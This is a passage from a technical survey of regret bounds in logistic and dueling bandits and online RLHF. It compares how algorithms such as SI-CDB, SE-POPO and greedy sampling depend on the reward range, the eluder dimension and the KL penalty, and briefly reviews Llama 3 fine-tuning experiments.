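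The nearly perpendicular directions show why the ceiling matters. Once a candidate is close to the truth, its gap error on an earlier input is its error on the new input times the overlap between the two directions. All these inputs have the same true slope, so the squared overlaps with earlier directions can sum to only about one. For two million directions in 2,900 dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/2,900. A sequence below the ceiling can therefore last only on the order of 2,900 steps, rather than two million.

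The first version of the paper localised by keeping only candidates that were accurate on every available action. Ben Yahmed and colleagues point out that a learner's chosen function can remain wrong about actions it never takes, so the number of rounds outside the restricted class could grow in proportion to T. The corrected definition counts a round as local if the chosen function has a small excess loss on the action taken in that round, which avoids this problem.

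### What the ceiling does to regret

Bakhtiari and colleagues analyse an optimistic algorithm that minimises costs between 0 and 1. Its confidence set contains every function whose total loss on past data is within β of the best fit's. In the logistic case, an action's expected cost is a logistic function of a linear score, but the costs need not be binary.

The analysis splits the rounds according to the excess loss of the chosen function on the chosen action. Below the ceiling, the localised dimension limits the total excess loss, which leads to a regret term that grows with √T. Above the ceiling, the counting argument limits the number of rounds to about 4β/ceiling times the dimension. Since the ceiling is of order e^(−S), this number is of order e^S, and each such round costs at most 1. Up to logarithms, and with β of order Sd, the regret is at most of order

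d√(S·η·T) + d²S²e^S,

where η is the expected cost of the best action. The second term still grows with T, but only logarithmically.

The proof does not guarantee that the rounds responsible for the exponential term come first. The theorem limits only their number, and the learner never finds out which rounds they were. A 2022 algorithm by Faury and co-workers puts them first, in a warm-up phase of deliberate exploration. Bakhtiari and colleagues avoid the warm-up because a reinforcement learner cannot visit arbitrary states on demand. They prove a similar bound for problems with several steps per episode, although their learner observes costs rather than comparisons.

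The exponential term can dominate for a long time. With ten features, S = 10 and a failure probability of 5 percent, the proof's constants allow more than 10¹⁵ rounds affected by that term. Much of that number comes from loose constants, since e^10 is only about 22,000. But the problem remains when constants are ignored. When η is about e^(−S), where the small-cost bound is most attractive, its first term exceeds the second only after e^(3S) rounds, ignoring d and powers of S. That is 3.3 million rounds for S = 5 and 10¹³ for S = 10.

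### Comparing two good items

In a logistic bandit, the best action may lie on a flat part of the curve, but two equally good items in a comparison have a reward gap of 0, where the slope is 1/4, however large their rewards are. Zhang and colleagues base their algorithm, SI-CDB, on this fact.

In each round the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, and picks two items from a finite set. As before, R contains the true rewards and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. Rewards lie between −B/2 and B/2, so the gap between two rewards is at most B. (Zhang and colleagues write B for half this range.) Their regret is the sum of both items' shortfalls. A round of SI-CDB has four steps.

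1. Fit a reward function r₁ to the past labels by maximum likelihood, and choose the item a that r₁ ranks highest.
2. Form a confidence set of all reward functions whose total log loss is within β of r₁'s. The radius β is of order B·log(N/δ), where N is a covering number and δ the permitted probability of failure.
3. Choose an opponent b and a function r₂ from the confidence set that together maximise r₁(b) + 2·[(r₂(b) − r₂(a)) − (r₁(b) − r₁(a))].
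4. Compare a with b and record the winner.

The score in step 3 is the opponent's estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose r₁ gives answers A, B and C their true values of 0, 1 and 5. The algorithm picks C first, and offering C against itself scores 5. B becomes the opponent only if some plausible function improves its position relative to C by more than 2. The function (0, 3.5, 5) would do so, giving B a score of 1 + 2 × 2.5 = 6. If no plausible function gives A or B a large enough bonus, the algorithm compares C with itself and has no regret. Running SI-CDB exactly takes a lot of computation, since step 3 searches jointly over the items and the whole confidence set.

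The coefficients in the score make the regret depend only on the pair that the learner actually compares. Write Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ* for the gap between a and b under r₁, r₂ and the true rewards r*. The best item a*, together with r*, was one of the choices available in step 3, so

2r*(a*) − r₁(a*) − 2r*(a) ≤ 2r₂(b) − r₁(b) − 2r₂(a).

Step 1 guarantees that r₁(a*) ≤ r₁(a). Substituting both inequalities into the round's regret, 2r*(a*) − r*(a) − r*(b), gives

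regret ≤ Δ₁ + Δ* − 2Δ₂ ≤ |Δ₁ − Δ*| + 2|Δ* − Δ₂|.

If both gap errors are at most u, the regret is at most 3u. The two shortfalls are non-negative, so their difference cannot exceed their sum. The true gap is therefore also at most 3u, and the estimated gaps are at most 4u. For u = 0.1, the slope over this range is at least 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25.

The theorem holds for every threshold u > 0, which appears only in the analysis. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

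3√(2TΓ/σ′(4u)) + 2B·(8κβ/u² + 1)·D + 4B.

The first term covers rounds in which both gap errors are at most u. Up to logarithms, Γ is β times the localised dimension with a ceiling of u²/8. The second term multiplies the number of other rounds by the largest possible regret per round, 2B. D is the localised dimension at the single scale u²/(2κ).

For linear rewards, Zhang and colleagues set u² = 1/κ and obtain, up to logarithms,

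d√(BT) + d²B²κ².

The first term matches a known lower bound in its dependence on d and T. It also improves on the dB^1.5·√T leading term of RCDB-S, an earlier algorithm for linear rewards. The square on κ arises because the bound on the localised dimension requires a ceiling of at most 1/(4κ), so u² must be of order 1/κ. The number of remaining rounds is proportional to κ/u², and therefore to κ².

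### Why one good item is not enough

In some applications only the first item matters. For example, a system might show users item a and compare it with b only to collect labels. A guarantee for a alone does not keep these comparisons informative, because even if a is the best item, a bad opponent can leave a gap as large as B.

Suppose a fourth answer D is worth 5.5, slightly more than C. A learner that always chooses C as its first item loses only 0.5 per round on that item. But if the second item is always A, the learner will struggle to find out that D is better. Estimating the difference between C and D to a standard error of 0.25 takes about 12,700 comparisons with A, half for C and half for D, compared with about 68 if C and D are compared directly.

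Small regret on both items prevents this, because the opponent must then be nearly as good as the first item. The two-item bound also limits the first item's regret, since neither item's regret can be negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend controlling the regret of both items even when only one matters.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues use the same fact without splitting the rounds. Their algorithm, GINOP, chooses the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus the largest disagreement between plausible functions about the pair's gap. This disagreement bounds the round's average regret ρ. Self-concordance makes the slope at the chosen pair at least 1/4 − ρ/2, so a small regret again implies a steep link. Adding up the rounds produces an inequality of the form

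total regret ≤ a + b·√(total regret),

where a grows like √T without a factor of κ, and b² contains κ but grows only logarithmically with T. It follows that the total regret is at most 2a + 2b².

In simulations with 30 items and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than methods whose guarantees depend on κ. Only MR-LPF, Kayal and colleagues' κ-free kernel algorithm, performed similarly. Accounting for local slopes can therefore help in practice well before the theorems guarantee it.

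### A bound for general reward classes

Zhang and colleagues bound the localised dimension only for linear rewards. For other classes, their theorem leaves open whether Γ contains an exponential factor. Their regret decomposition can be used with the ordinary dimension of ΔR instead of Γ. The following argument, with u = 1/3, is a direct calculation, not a published theorem.

1. Count the rounds with a large gap error. The confidence set keeps the total excess loss of r₁ and r₂ on past pairs below 4β. Because the slope is at least 1/κ, their squared gap errors sum to at most 8κβ. By the counting lemma, each function misses the current gap by more than 1/3 in at most (1 + 72κβ)·dim(ΔR, 1/3) rounds.
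2. Consider the remaining rounds, in which the true gap is at most 1 and the true slope at least 0.197. The current r₁ or r₂ may still be badly wrong about an earlier pair of this kind. A self-concordance lemma that *Learning What to Recommend* takes from earlier work on logistic bandits covers this case. If a function's gap error is e, its excess loss is at least σ′(true gap)·e²/(2 + |e|). Gap errors never exceed 2B, so the squared errors on these earlier pairs sum to at most 41(1 + B)β.
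3. Add up the gap errors in the remaining rounds with the counting lemma for ΔR, using 41(1 + B)β as the limit on past squared errors.

Up to constants and logarithms, the total regret is at most

√(dim(ΔR, 1/T)·B·β·T) + κ·B·β·dim(ΔR, 1/3).

The term with √T is therefore polynomial in B for any reward class whose difference class has a small dimension. For linear rewards the bound becomes dB√T + κd²B². Its first term is larger than Zhang and colleagues' by a factor of √B, but its second term has κ where theirs has κ².

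### What remains exponential?

All the bounds still contain κ, which grows like e^B, in a term without √T. The table compares the bounds for linear rewards. Its last column gives the number of rounds after which the √T term becomes larger, for ten features and B = 5. These numbers ignore constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for rough comparison.

| Source | Feedback | √T term | Additive term | Rounds until the √T term dominates |
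|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faury and colleagues | Success or failure of one action | d√T | κd² | 2 million |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | Comparisons | d√T | κd³ | 230 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | Comparisons | d√(BT) | κ²d²B² | 6 trillion |
| Direct calculation above | Comparisons | dB√T | κd²B² | 57 million |

For logistic bandits, some exponential loss is unavoidable. In Dong and colleagues' construction, where only one of N actions is good, every algorithm's total loss is at least proportional to N. N can be about e^(S/8) if the number of features d grows in proportion to S, so no polynomial in d and S can replace the exponential term.

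That argument does not carry over directly to comparisons, because the learner may be able to compare two bad actions. The small difference between their rewards depends on which action is the good one, so the outcome can give some information about which one it is. Zhang and colleagues report that SE-POPO, an algorithm for fine-tuning from preferences that updates its opponent in stages, has a reward guarantee that is polynomial in the reward range.

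## Does the choice of opponent remove the exponential cost?

The claim that exponential dependence on the reward range is unavoidable comes from research on fine-tuning language models. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call it "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and point out that every earlier guarantee contains it. In their own theorem, the error after T comparisons is proportional to e^(2B)/√T, apart from factors that grow more slowly with B or depend on the class of policies. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy therefore grows like e^(4B), which is about 500 million at B = 5.

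Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, treat this claim as a conjecture and argue that it is false. Their R_max is the gap range B. They attribute the exponential factor to the choice of opponent, and their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces a weak opponent with stronger ones as learning proceeds.

### How a badly chosen opponent slows learning

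XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, compares an answer from the current model with one from the reference model, which is the model before preference training. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example in which this kind of sampling fails for a long time. Three answers have rewards 0, B − 2 and B. The reference model almost always gives the answer with reward 0, and gives each of the other two with a small probability p.

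Nearly every comparison then compares some answer with the worthless one, which loses to both good answers. An optimistic learner assigns both good answers the maximum reward B and picks each of them equally often. If the penalty for moving away from the reference model is weak, the learner loses about 1 unit of reward per round. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the learner loses at least 0.01 per round for the first min(1/p, e^B/2) rounds. At B = 10 and a small enough p, that is about 11,000 rounds. If the learner compared the two good answers directly, the better one would win 88 percent of the time.

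Drawing both answers from the current model can fail too. Li and Yan show this for VPO, an algorithm whose exploration bonus favours answers that might be much better than a fixed baseline. Suppose one answer is worth 1, two others are worth 0, and the baseline mostly gives the answer worth 1. With probability 4/9, the first comparison does not include the best answer. The bonus then pushes the best answer's estimated reward down to 0 and the reward of one of the others up to B, so the new policy almost never draws the best answer. Further comparisons between the two answers worth 0 cannot correct the mistake, because they give no information about the best answer, even though their reward gap is 0, where the link is steepest. The failure can last for about e^(B/β)/2 rounds, where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model.

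A useful opponent must therefore have a reward close enough to the candidate's to leave the outcome uncertain, and the comparison must provide information the learner still needs.

### Improving the opponent in stages

SE-POPO runs in about B stages of T comparisons each. Each stage uses a fixed policy as the opponent, and the first stage uses the reference model. Each round has three steps.

1. Draw one answer from the current policy and one from the opponent, and record which wins.
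2. Choose the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood of all labels so far plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to how often that function's own best policy should beat the opponent.
3. Use the best policy for the chosen reward function in the next round.

At the end of the stage, a random mixture of the stage's policies becomes the next opponent.

The bonus makes the learner optimistic about its win rate instead of its reward. If an answer's estimated reward is 5 units above the opponent's, raising it by 3 more units adds less than 0.007 to the predicted win rate. The learner therefore gains little by pursuing very high rewards that would be hard to confirm through comparisons with this opponent.

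A lemma converts win rates back into rewards. Let x be the candidate, y the opponent and x* the best answer. If x is at most 1 unit better than y, then

r(x*) − r(x) ≤ 20B · [σ(r(x*) − r(y)) − σ(r(x) − r(y))].

The proof has three cases.

- If x* beats the opponent at least 80 percent of the time, the win rates differ by more than 1/20, because x wins at most 73.1 percent. The reward shortfall is at most B, so the inequality holds.
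- If x wins at most 45 percent of the time, the win rates again differ by at least 1/20, because x* is at least as good as the opponent and wins at least half of its comparisons.
- Otherwise both win rates lie between 45 and 80 percent. The slope of the link is at least 0.16 there, so the reward shortfall is at most 6.25 times the win-rate shortfall.

Suppose the best answer is worth 5, the candidate 1 and the opponent 0. The reward shortfall of 4 is about 15 times the win-rate shortfall of 0.262, well below the lemma's limit of 100. The condition on the opponent is necessary. If the best answer is worth 5.5, the candidate 5 and the opponent 0, the reward shortfall of 0.5 is about 190 times the win-rate shortfall, which exceeds the limit of 110 that the lemma's formula would give.

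The early stages bring the opponent close enough for the lemma to apply. An opponent 5 units below the best answer loses to it 99.3 percent of the time. A policy that nearly matches this win rate must usually give answers more than 1 unit better than the opponent, since any other answer wins at most 73.1 percent of the time. Each stage therefore moves the opponent at least 1 unit closer to the best answer on nearly all prompts, until it is within 1 unit. Every candidate then satisfies the lemma's condition, and the last stage can find a nearly optimal policy.

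With a weak enough penalty for leaving the reference model, the total number of comparisons is of order

d · B⁷ · log|R|/ε²,

up to logarithms, where |R| is the number of reward functions, ε the permitted loss of reward and d a number of features. Three factors of B enter the error. One comes from the lemma, another from adding up errors over B stages, and the third from prompts on which the opponent is still weak, where the loss can be as large as B. The error is therefore of order B³·√(d·log|R|/T), so each stage needs a number of comparisons proportional to B⁶, and there are about B stages. At B = 10, B⁷ is 10 million, whereas e^(4B) is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

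### How many features does the theorem need?

The main theorem assumes that the win probability is linear in d known features of the prompt and the two answers, so the d in this bound counts those features, not the features of a linear reward function. A Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards does not satisfy this assumption with the same features, because its win probability is a logistic function of the difference in rewards.

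Adding features can always make a finite class fit the assumption, for example by setting aside one feature for each reward function. The number required may be very large, as the nearly perpendicular directions of Bakhtiari and colleagues show. With S = d − 1 = 200, where d now counts reward features, 201 features describe 8.9 million candidates and as many items. Against the zero-feature opponent x₀, candidate j predicts a win rate of 1/2 for item j and less than e^(−20) for every other item.

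These predictions form a table with one row per candidate and one column per item. In every row, the diagonal entry is 1/2 and the other entries add up to less than 0.02, so the table has full rank. A linear model of the win probabilities therefore needs at least 8.9 million features. The bound is polynomial in B only because it treats the number of features as a separate quantity, which can itself grow exponentially in B.

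An appendix to the SE-POPO paper replaces d by a more general measure, the preference-based generalized eluder coefficient. For a fixed opponent, it is the smallest number D such that, for any sequence of policies and candidate reward functions, the win-rate errors over T rounds sum to at most

√(D · Q) + √(D · T).

Here Q is the sum, over all rounds, of the squared errors that each round's candidate makes on earlier rounds. Chen, Chen and colleagues do not bound D for the Bradley–Terry model.

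D can also be exponentially large with the same items. Round j uses candidate j and its best policy. Item j and x₀ tie for best under that candidate, so with a uniform reference policy and a weak penalty, the policy plays each about half the time. The error in every round is about 1/4, while Q is close to zero. Over T = 8.9 million rounds, the total error of T/4 can be at most about √(D·T), so D is at least about T/16, or 555,000.

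As before, the learner has to resolve this uncertainty only if item j beats x₀ under candidate j. The lower bound of Dong and colleagues for logistic bandits then applies directly to win-rate regret, so no algorithm confined to one such opponent can have a guarantee polynomial in B and the number of reward features. SE-POPO's proof for linear rewards requires every stage to succeed against its fixed opponent, which may be impossible in the first stage, so a better complexity measure would not be enough to repair the proof.

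The exponential factor also reappears in work that assumes linear rewards from the start. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses SE-POPO's win-rate regret and also updates the opponent at intervals. Its algorithm, DEPO, adds a bonus for pairs whose features earlier comparisons have covered poorly. The width of DEPO's confidence intervals for reward gaps is proportional to κ.

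### Comparing two bad items

Changing the opponent helps with the nearly perpendicular items, even if the new opponent is not a good one. The calculation below compares two ways of identifying the true candidate.

Suppose candidate k is true, and let the directions uⱼ be random unit vectors in 200 dimensions. With S = 200, nearly every item has a reward of about −100, so a comparison with x₀ almost always has the same result. The result is informative only if the learner compares x₀ with item k, which wins half the time. Before the learner knows anything about k, one comparison with x₀ provides about 1.3 millionths of a bit of information on average. Trying the items one after another takes about 13 million comparisons.

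Now compare two random items xᵢ and xⱼ with each other. The rewards of about −100 cancel, leaving a gap of

(S/2) · (uᵢ − uⱼ)·uₖ.

The gap has a standard deviation of √(S/2) = 10, and its sign depends on k. About half of the candidates predict that xᵢ will almost certainly win, and most of the others predict the opposite, so one answer rules out nearly half of them. Each answer gives about 0.8 bits of information on average, less than a full bit because some gaps are close to zero. Identifying one of 8.9 million candidates takes about 23 bits, and about 50 random comparisons are enough to do so with 99 percent probability.

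When the learner doesn't know the sign of the gap, one comparison with a gap of 10 usually reveals it. The earlier finding that such comparisons are nearly useless still holds when the learner already knows the sign and needs to measure the size of the gap.

The advantage remains at a more ordinary reward range. The second column of the table uses the earlier example, with S = 20, 2,900 dimensions and B = 12.

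| | S = 200, 200 dimensions | S = 20, 2,900 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 8.9 million | 2.0 million |
| Typical gap between two random items | 10 | 0.26 |
| Information from comparing them | 0.8 bits | 0.012 bits |
| Random comparisons needed | about 50 | about 4,400 |
| Comparisons with x₀ needed | about 13 million | about 3 million |

In the second case, the gaps are so small that each answer is close to a coin flip, but many answers together still provide information. Comparisons with x₀ fail because almost all candidates make the same prediction.

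The calculation assumes that the learner can check every candidate against the data and pair any two items. With a language model, pairing any two items would require all of them to be answers to the same prompt. The calculation also counts only the number of comparisons, not the regret they incur. At S = 200, both items in a random pair are about 100 units worse than the best item, so an algorithm that tries to keep its regret low in every round might never offer such a pair.

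SE-POPO could benefit from these comparisons even though its proof does not cover them. If the first stage against x₀ fails after trying many bad items, the next opponent is a mixture of those items. Comparing other items with this mixture would be informative.

### What holds for the Bradley–Terry model itself

Li and Yan prove a polynomial bound without assuming linear probabilities. Their algorithm compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. It also measures the exploration bonus relative to the current policy instead of a fixed baseline, so these comparisons reduce the uncertainty that the bonus targets.

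For A answers to a single prompt, with no penalty for leaving the reference model, the regret is of order

(A^1.5 · B^1.5 + A² · B) · √T,

up to logarithms. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the rewards of different answers need not be related. For a small set of answers, this refutes the claim that exponential dependence on the reward range is intrinsic to the model.

The bound is of little use for a large set because it ignores similarity between answers. With 8.9 million items, A² is about 8 × 10¹³. Features are supposed to remove this dependence on A, but the published bounds for linear rewards that do so under the logistic link still contain κ, sometimes only in an additive term like the κd³ of Ben Yahmed and colleagues. None of these bounds is polynomial in both B and the number of reward features, but the lower bound for logistic bandits does not rule out such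 a bound when the learner can choose both items.

### Tests on a language model

Chen, Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three iterations, with a reward model as the judge. They compared it with XPO and with iterative DPO (direct preference optimization). DPO trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and the iterative version collects new comparisons between training rounds.

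On held-out prompts from the training distribution, the final SE-POPO model had a win rate of 73.3 percent, compared with 73.0 for XPO and 72.4 for DPO. The differences were larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a different judge, where the length-adjusted scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1. However, the experimenters used AlpacaEval to choose the strength of the exploration bonus for SE-POPO and XPO, so these scores probably overstate both methods' advantage over DPO.

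These results provide little evidence about improving the opponent in stages, because all three methods in the experiments drew both answers from the current model and differed only in their training objectives. The comparison therefore tests SE-POPO's bonus, which was off in the third iteration.

A separate experiment with iterative DPO varied the opponent. One version drew both answers from the current model, and the other drew one of them from the initial model. After three iterations, their win rates against the initial model were close, at 91.2 and 89.4 percent, but their average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table for this experiment appears to have swapped the two rewards, since the main results give −0.02 for the first version.) Saturation against a weak opponent would be expected to produce a small difference in win rate despite a large difference in reward.

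## Does the dimension matter when the policy stays near a reference model?

In the hard examples so far, the learner has to find a good item that it would otherwise rarely choose. Such searches matter less in language-model training, because developers usually penalise the model for moving away from the reference model. SE-POPO's objective includes this penalty too, but the bound given above assumes that the penalty is weak. If it is strong, ordinary sampling covers every response that matters, and a regret bound need not depend on the eluder dimension.

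### The penalised objective

A policy π assigns a probability π(a|x) to each response a to a prompt x. The learner tries to maximise

J(π) = average reward of π − (1/η) · KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over the responses that π gives, and it is zero if the two policies agree. A small η means a strong penalty. For a reward function r, the best policy is

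π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · e^(η·r(x,a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then e^(ηr) and Z both lie between 1 and e^η. The best policy's probabilities are therefore within a factor of e^η of the reference model's, whatever the reward function.

Suppose answers A, B and C have rescaled rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1, and the reference model gives them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. The best policy gives C 22 percent of the time if η = 1 and 91 percent if η = 5. If the reference model gives some other answer once in a million times, the best policy for η = 1 gives it at most 2.7 times in a million, so a learner that never discovers this answer loses almost nothing.

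The penalty also makes regret less sensitive to small errors in the estimated rewards. Regret now compares J for the learner's policy with J for the best policy π*. If the learner plays the best policy π̂ for its estimated rewards, its regret in that round is exactly KL(π̂, π*)/η, which grows with the square of the error when the error is small. In the example with η = 1, underestimating C by 0.1 adds 0.0008 to the regret, and underestimating it by 0.2 adds 0.0032. The earlier bounds summed the errors themselves, which gave a total of order √T, while the squared errors sum to order log T.

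### Two eluder dimensions for greedy sampling

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses this to show that a learner needs no exploration bonus. In each round, the learner fits its model to past comparisons by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy under the fitted model. It then draws one response from this policy and one from the reference model, and a judge picks the better one. Only the learned policy counts toward regret.

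The paper covers both Bradley–Terry preferences and general preferences, which may contain cycles. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) treats general preferences as a game between two policies. Each policy tries to win comparisons and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The learner looks for the equilibrium policy, which no opponent can beat once the penalties are included. The learner's regret is how far its penalised win rate against the strongest opponent falls below one half.

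Each preference model has its own eluder dimension, but both follow the same formula. Instead of counting surprises, they add up squared uncertainties. For a class F and a constant λ > 0, the squared uncertainty of a new pair is the largest value, over all f and g in F, of

(f(new pair) − g(new pair))² / (λ + sum of (f − g)² over earlier pairs).

The dimension is the largest total that T pairs can produce, with each term capped at 1. Only the class F differs:

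- For general preferences, F is the probability class P.
- For Bradley–Terry preferences, F is the difference class ΔR.

If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the analysis can use the dimension of either P or ΔR. The slope bounds used for the transfer bound imply that the dimension of P at λ is at most r² times the dimension of ΔR at κ²λ. With rewards between 0 and 1, r² is only 1.6, so the choice hardly matters, but at B = 5, r² is 1,400.

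Both regret bounds are proportional to the dimension times log(NT/δ), where N is the number of functions in the class. The main theorems state a factor of e^η, but the full calculations give ηe^(2η) for Bradley–Terry preferences and ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η) for general ones. With the paper's constants, the last two factors are about 80 and 130,000 at η = 1.

### How past sampling replaces the dimension

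Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse the same algorithm and remove the dimension. For Bradley–Terry preferences with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove regret of order

η · e^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ).

The argument is simplest when the learner sees ratings instead of comparisons.

1. The regret of round t is at most η times the expected squared error of the fitted rewards under a policy π′. This π′ is the best policy for some weighted average of the fitted and true rewards.
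2. Least-squares fitting keeps the errors on past data small. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected squared errors under the t − 1 earlier policies sum to at most 72·log(2NT³/δ).
3. All these policies stay within a factor of e^η of the reference model, so π′ stays within e^(2η) of each earlier policy. The error under π′ is therefore at most e^(2η) times the average error under the earlier policies, or 72·e^(2η)·log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).
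4. Adding up 1/(t − 1) over T rounds gives at most 1 + log T.

Step 3 replaces the counting lemma used before. The new response now comes from a policy that earlier policies already covered, rather than from an adversary.

The class with one free constant per prompt shows how much smaller the new bound can be. With a million prompts and a million candidates, dim(ΔR) was at least 999,999, while the new bound contains only log N, which is 13.8. Any two candidates disagree about within-prompt comparisons at only two of the prompts, so choosing the wrong one is almost never detectable or harmful at a randomly chosen prompt.

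The argument requires prompts to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Suppose instead that an adversary presents prompts 1, 2, 3, ..., and that the candidate reward functions for one of two equally likely responses are the threshold functions described earlier. The true rewards are all zero, but the learner breaks ties by choosing the function whose cut-off is at the current prompt. With η = 1, the learner loses 0.11 in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

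Comparisons change this proof very little. They determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, but that constant does not affect the best policy, so the proof can subtract the average error under the reference model. Converting probabilities into reward gaps makes the bound's leading constant about 2.5 times larger than with ratings, but its dependence on η, T and N stays the same.

For general preferences, Wang, Hong and Wang obtain a bound of η·e^(3η)·log T·log(NT/δ), where N now counts the functions in P. The extra e^η comes from comparing the learned policy with its strongest opponent. Their analysis also improves the bound that still depends on the dimension. At η = 1, the factor multiplying the dimension and the logarithm falls from about 130,000 to about 26.

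The proof makes little use of the learner's ability to adapt. If the learner could collect its labels separately, by comparing two responses from the reference model, π′ would be within a factor of e^η of the sampling policy instead of e^(2η). The same steps would then bound the regret of the learned policies by η·e^η·log T·log(NT/δ). The theorem therefore does not show that sampling from the current policy is better than sampling from the reference model.

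### When the penalty is weak

An example with two answers shows that greedy sampling can need a number of rounds exponential in η. Suppose a common answer is worth 0 and a rare one is worth 1, and the reference model gives the rare answer with probability e^(−η). The best policy gives it about half the time. Until the learner samples the rare answer, a fit that assigns it 0 matches the data perfectly. A greedy learner that uses this fit copies the reference model, so it takes about e^η rounds on average to sample the rare answer. At η = 10, that is about 22,000 rounds, with a loss of about 0.07 per round. Whether the full e^(2η) is necessary remains open.

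An optimistic learner avoids the wait by choosing uncertain responses deliberately. BT-UCB, also from Wang, Hong and Wang, selects the opponent whose comparison with the learned policy's response is most uncertain. Its regret is at most of order

min(η · dim(ΔR), √(dim(ΔR) · T)),

up to logarithms, where the dimension is again the sum of squared uncertainties. This contains no exponential in η, but the dimension is back. For linear rewards with d features, the dimension is of order d·log T, so the greedy bound is smaller only if e^(2η) is below d. Ignoring constants, η must be below about 1.2 for ten features and 3.5 for a thousand.

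In one simulation with ratings, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, greedy sampling had much lower regret than an optimistic method at small and moderate η, but the optimistic method had lower regret at large η. The dimension is small for any class of five functions, so this simulation tests the value of exploration more than the effect of the dimension. In the simulations of *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, with preference feedback and η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods.

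Real training may use penalties far too weak for the greedy bound to be useful. Ye and colleagues cite a training run in which the average ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities exceeded e^25. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy can reach such a ratio only if η is at least 25, which makes the factor e^(2η) at least 5 × 10²¹.

### Two separate exponentials

If rewards lie between 0 and B, the bound contains two exponentials. The best policy can now differ from the reference model by a factor of e^(ηB), so step 3 introduces a factor of e^(2ηB). The e^(2ηB) factor measures coverage and would also appear with ratings. Comparisons introduce the curvature constant κ, which is about e^B for large B.

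The published proofs assume rewards between 0 and 1, where κ is only 5.1, and treat it as a constant. Extending them directly would multiply the squared errors by κ², since each gap error can be κ times the probability error. (The proof in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* multiplies the squared errors by its bound on κ without squaring it, which its argument does not justify.)

A more careful calculation does need only one factor of κ. Maximum likelihood controls the squared Hellinger distance H², a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is more sensitive than squared error when one outcome is rare. For the logistic link, two gaps u and v satisfy

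(u − v)² ≤ (π²/2) · κ · H²,

where π is the number 3.14…. The total squared Hellinger distance on past comparisons is of order log(N/δ), so the greedy regret becomes

η · κ · e^(2ηB) · log T · log(NT/δ),

up to constants.

| Reward range B | η | Coverage factor e^(2ηB) | Link factor κ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 38 |
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 5.1 | 112,000 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 150 | 1,100 |
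| 5 | 1 | 22,000 | 150 | 3.3 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 22,000 | 163,000 |

Dividing rewards by B and multiplying η by B changes neither the best policy nor the coverage factor, which depends only on the product ηB. As before, the link factor doesn't change either. A stronger penalty therefore reduces the coverage factor but not the link factor.

When the penalty is weak and the reward range is wide, the same calculation changes the regret bound for BT-UCB to min(ηκ·dim(ΔR), √(κ·dim(ΔR)·T)), again up to logarithms. As the penalty disappears, the bound returns to order √T, with both the dimension and κ in the leading term.

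The bound for general preferences contains no κ, even if the judge follows a Bradley–Terry model with B = 10. However, its regret is measured in win probabilities, and this regret can be small even when the loss of reward is large.

### Trading the penalty for better coverage

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the exponential in η by assuming more about the data. In their model, x beats y with probability

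σ(φ(x)ᵀ Θ φ(y)),

where φ gives each response d features and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. Linear Bradley–Terry rewards are a special case if one feature always equals 1. The model also allows cycles. Take three responses whose two features form unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and let Θ have the entries 2 and −2 off the diagonal. Each response then beats the next one around the circle with probability 0.85.

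The learner again plays the equilibrium policy for its current estimate, but it draws the opponent from an exploration policy that covers every feature direction. Let C be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under this policy, so that a small C means that some direction is poorly covered. For a KL penalty and the logistic link, the regret is at most of order

min(η · κ · d⁴ · (log T)²/C, √(κ/C) · d² · √T · log T).

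The factor 1/C, which is at least d, replaces the exponential in η. As the penalty weakens, the bound changes smoothly from logarithmic to √T growth, while the earlier greedy bound, as Lee and colleagues point out, becomes meaningless. Their proof needs only a strongly convex penalty, so it also applies to penalties other than KL.

κ remains in the bound although regret is in win probabilities, because the proof first estimates Θ. A form of the eluder dimension remains as well. The quantity inside σ is linear in the d² products of the two responses' features, and the proof adds up squared uncertainties over those products, which contributes one of the two factors of d². The other comes from the size of the confidence set.

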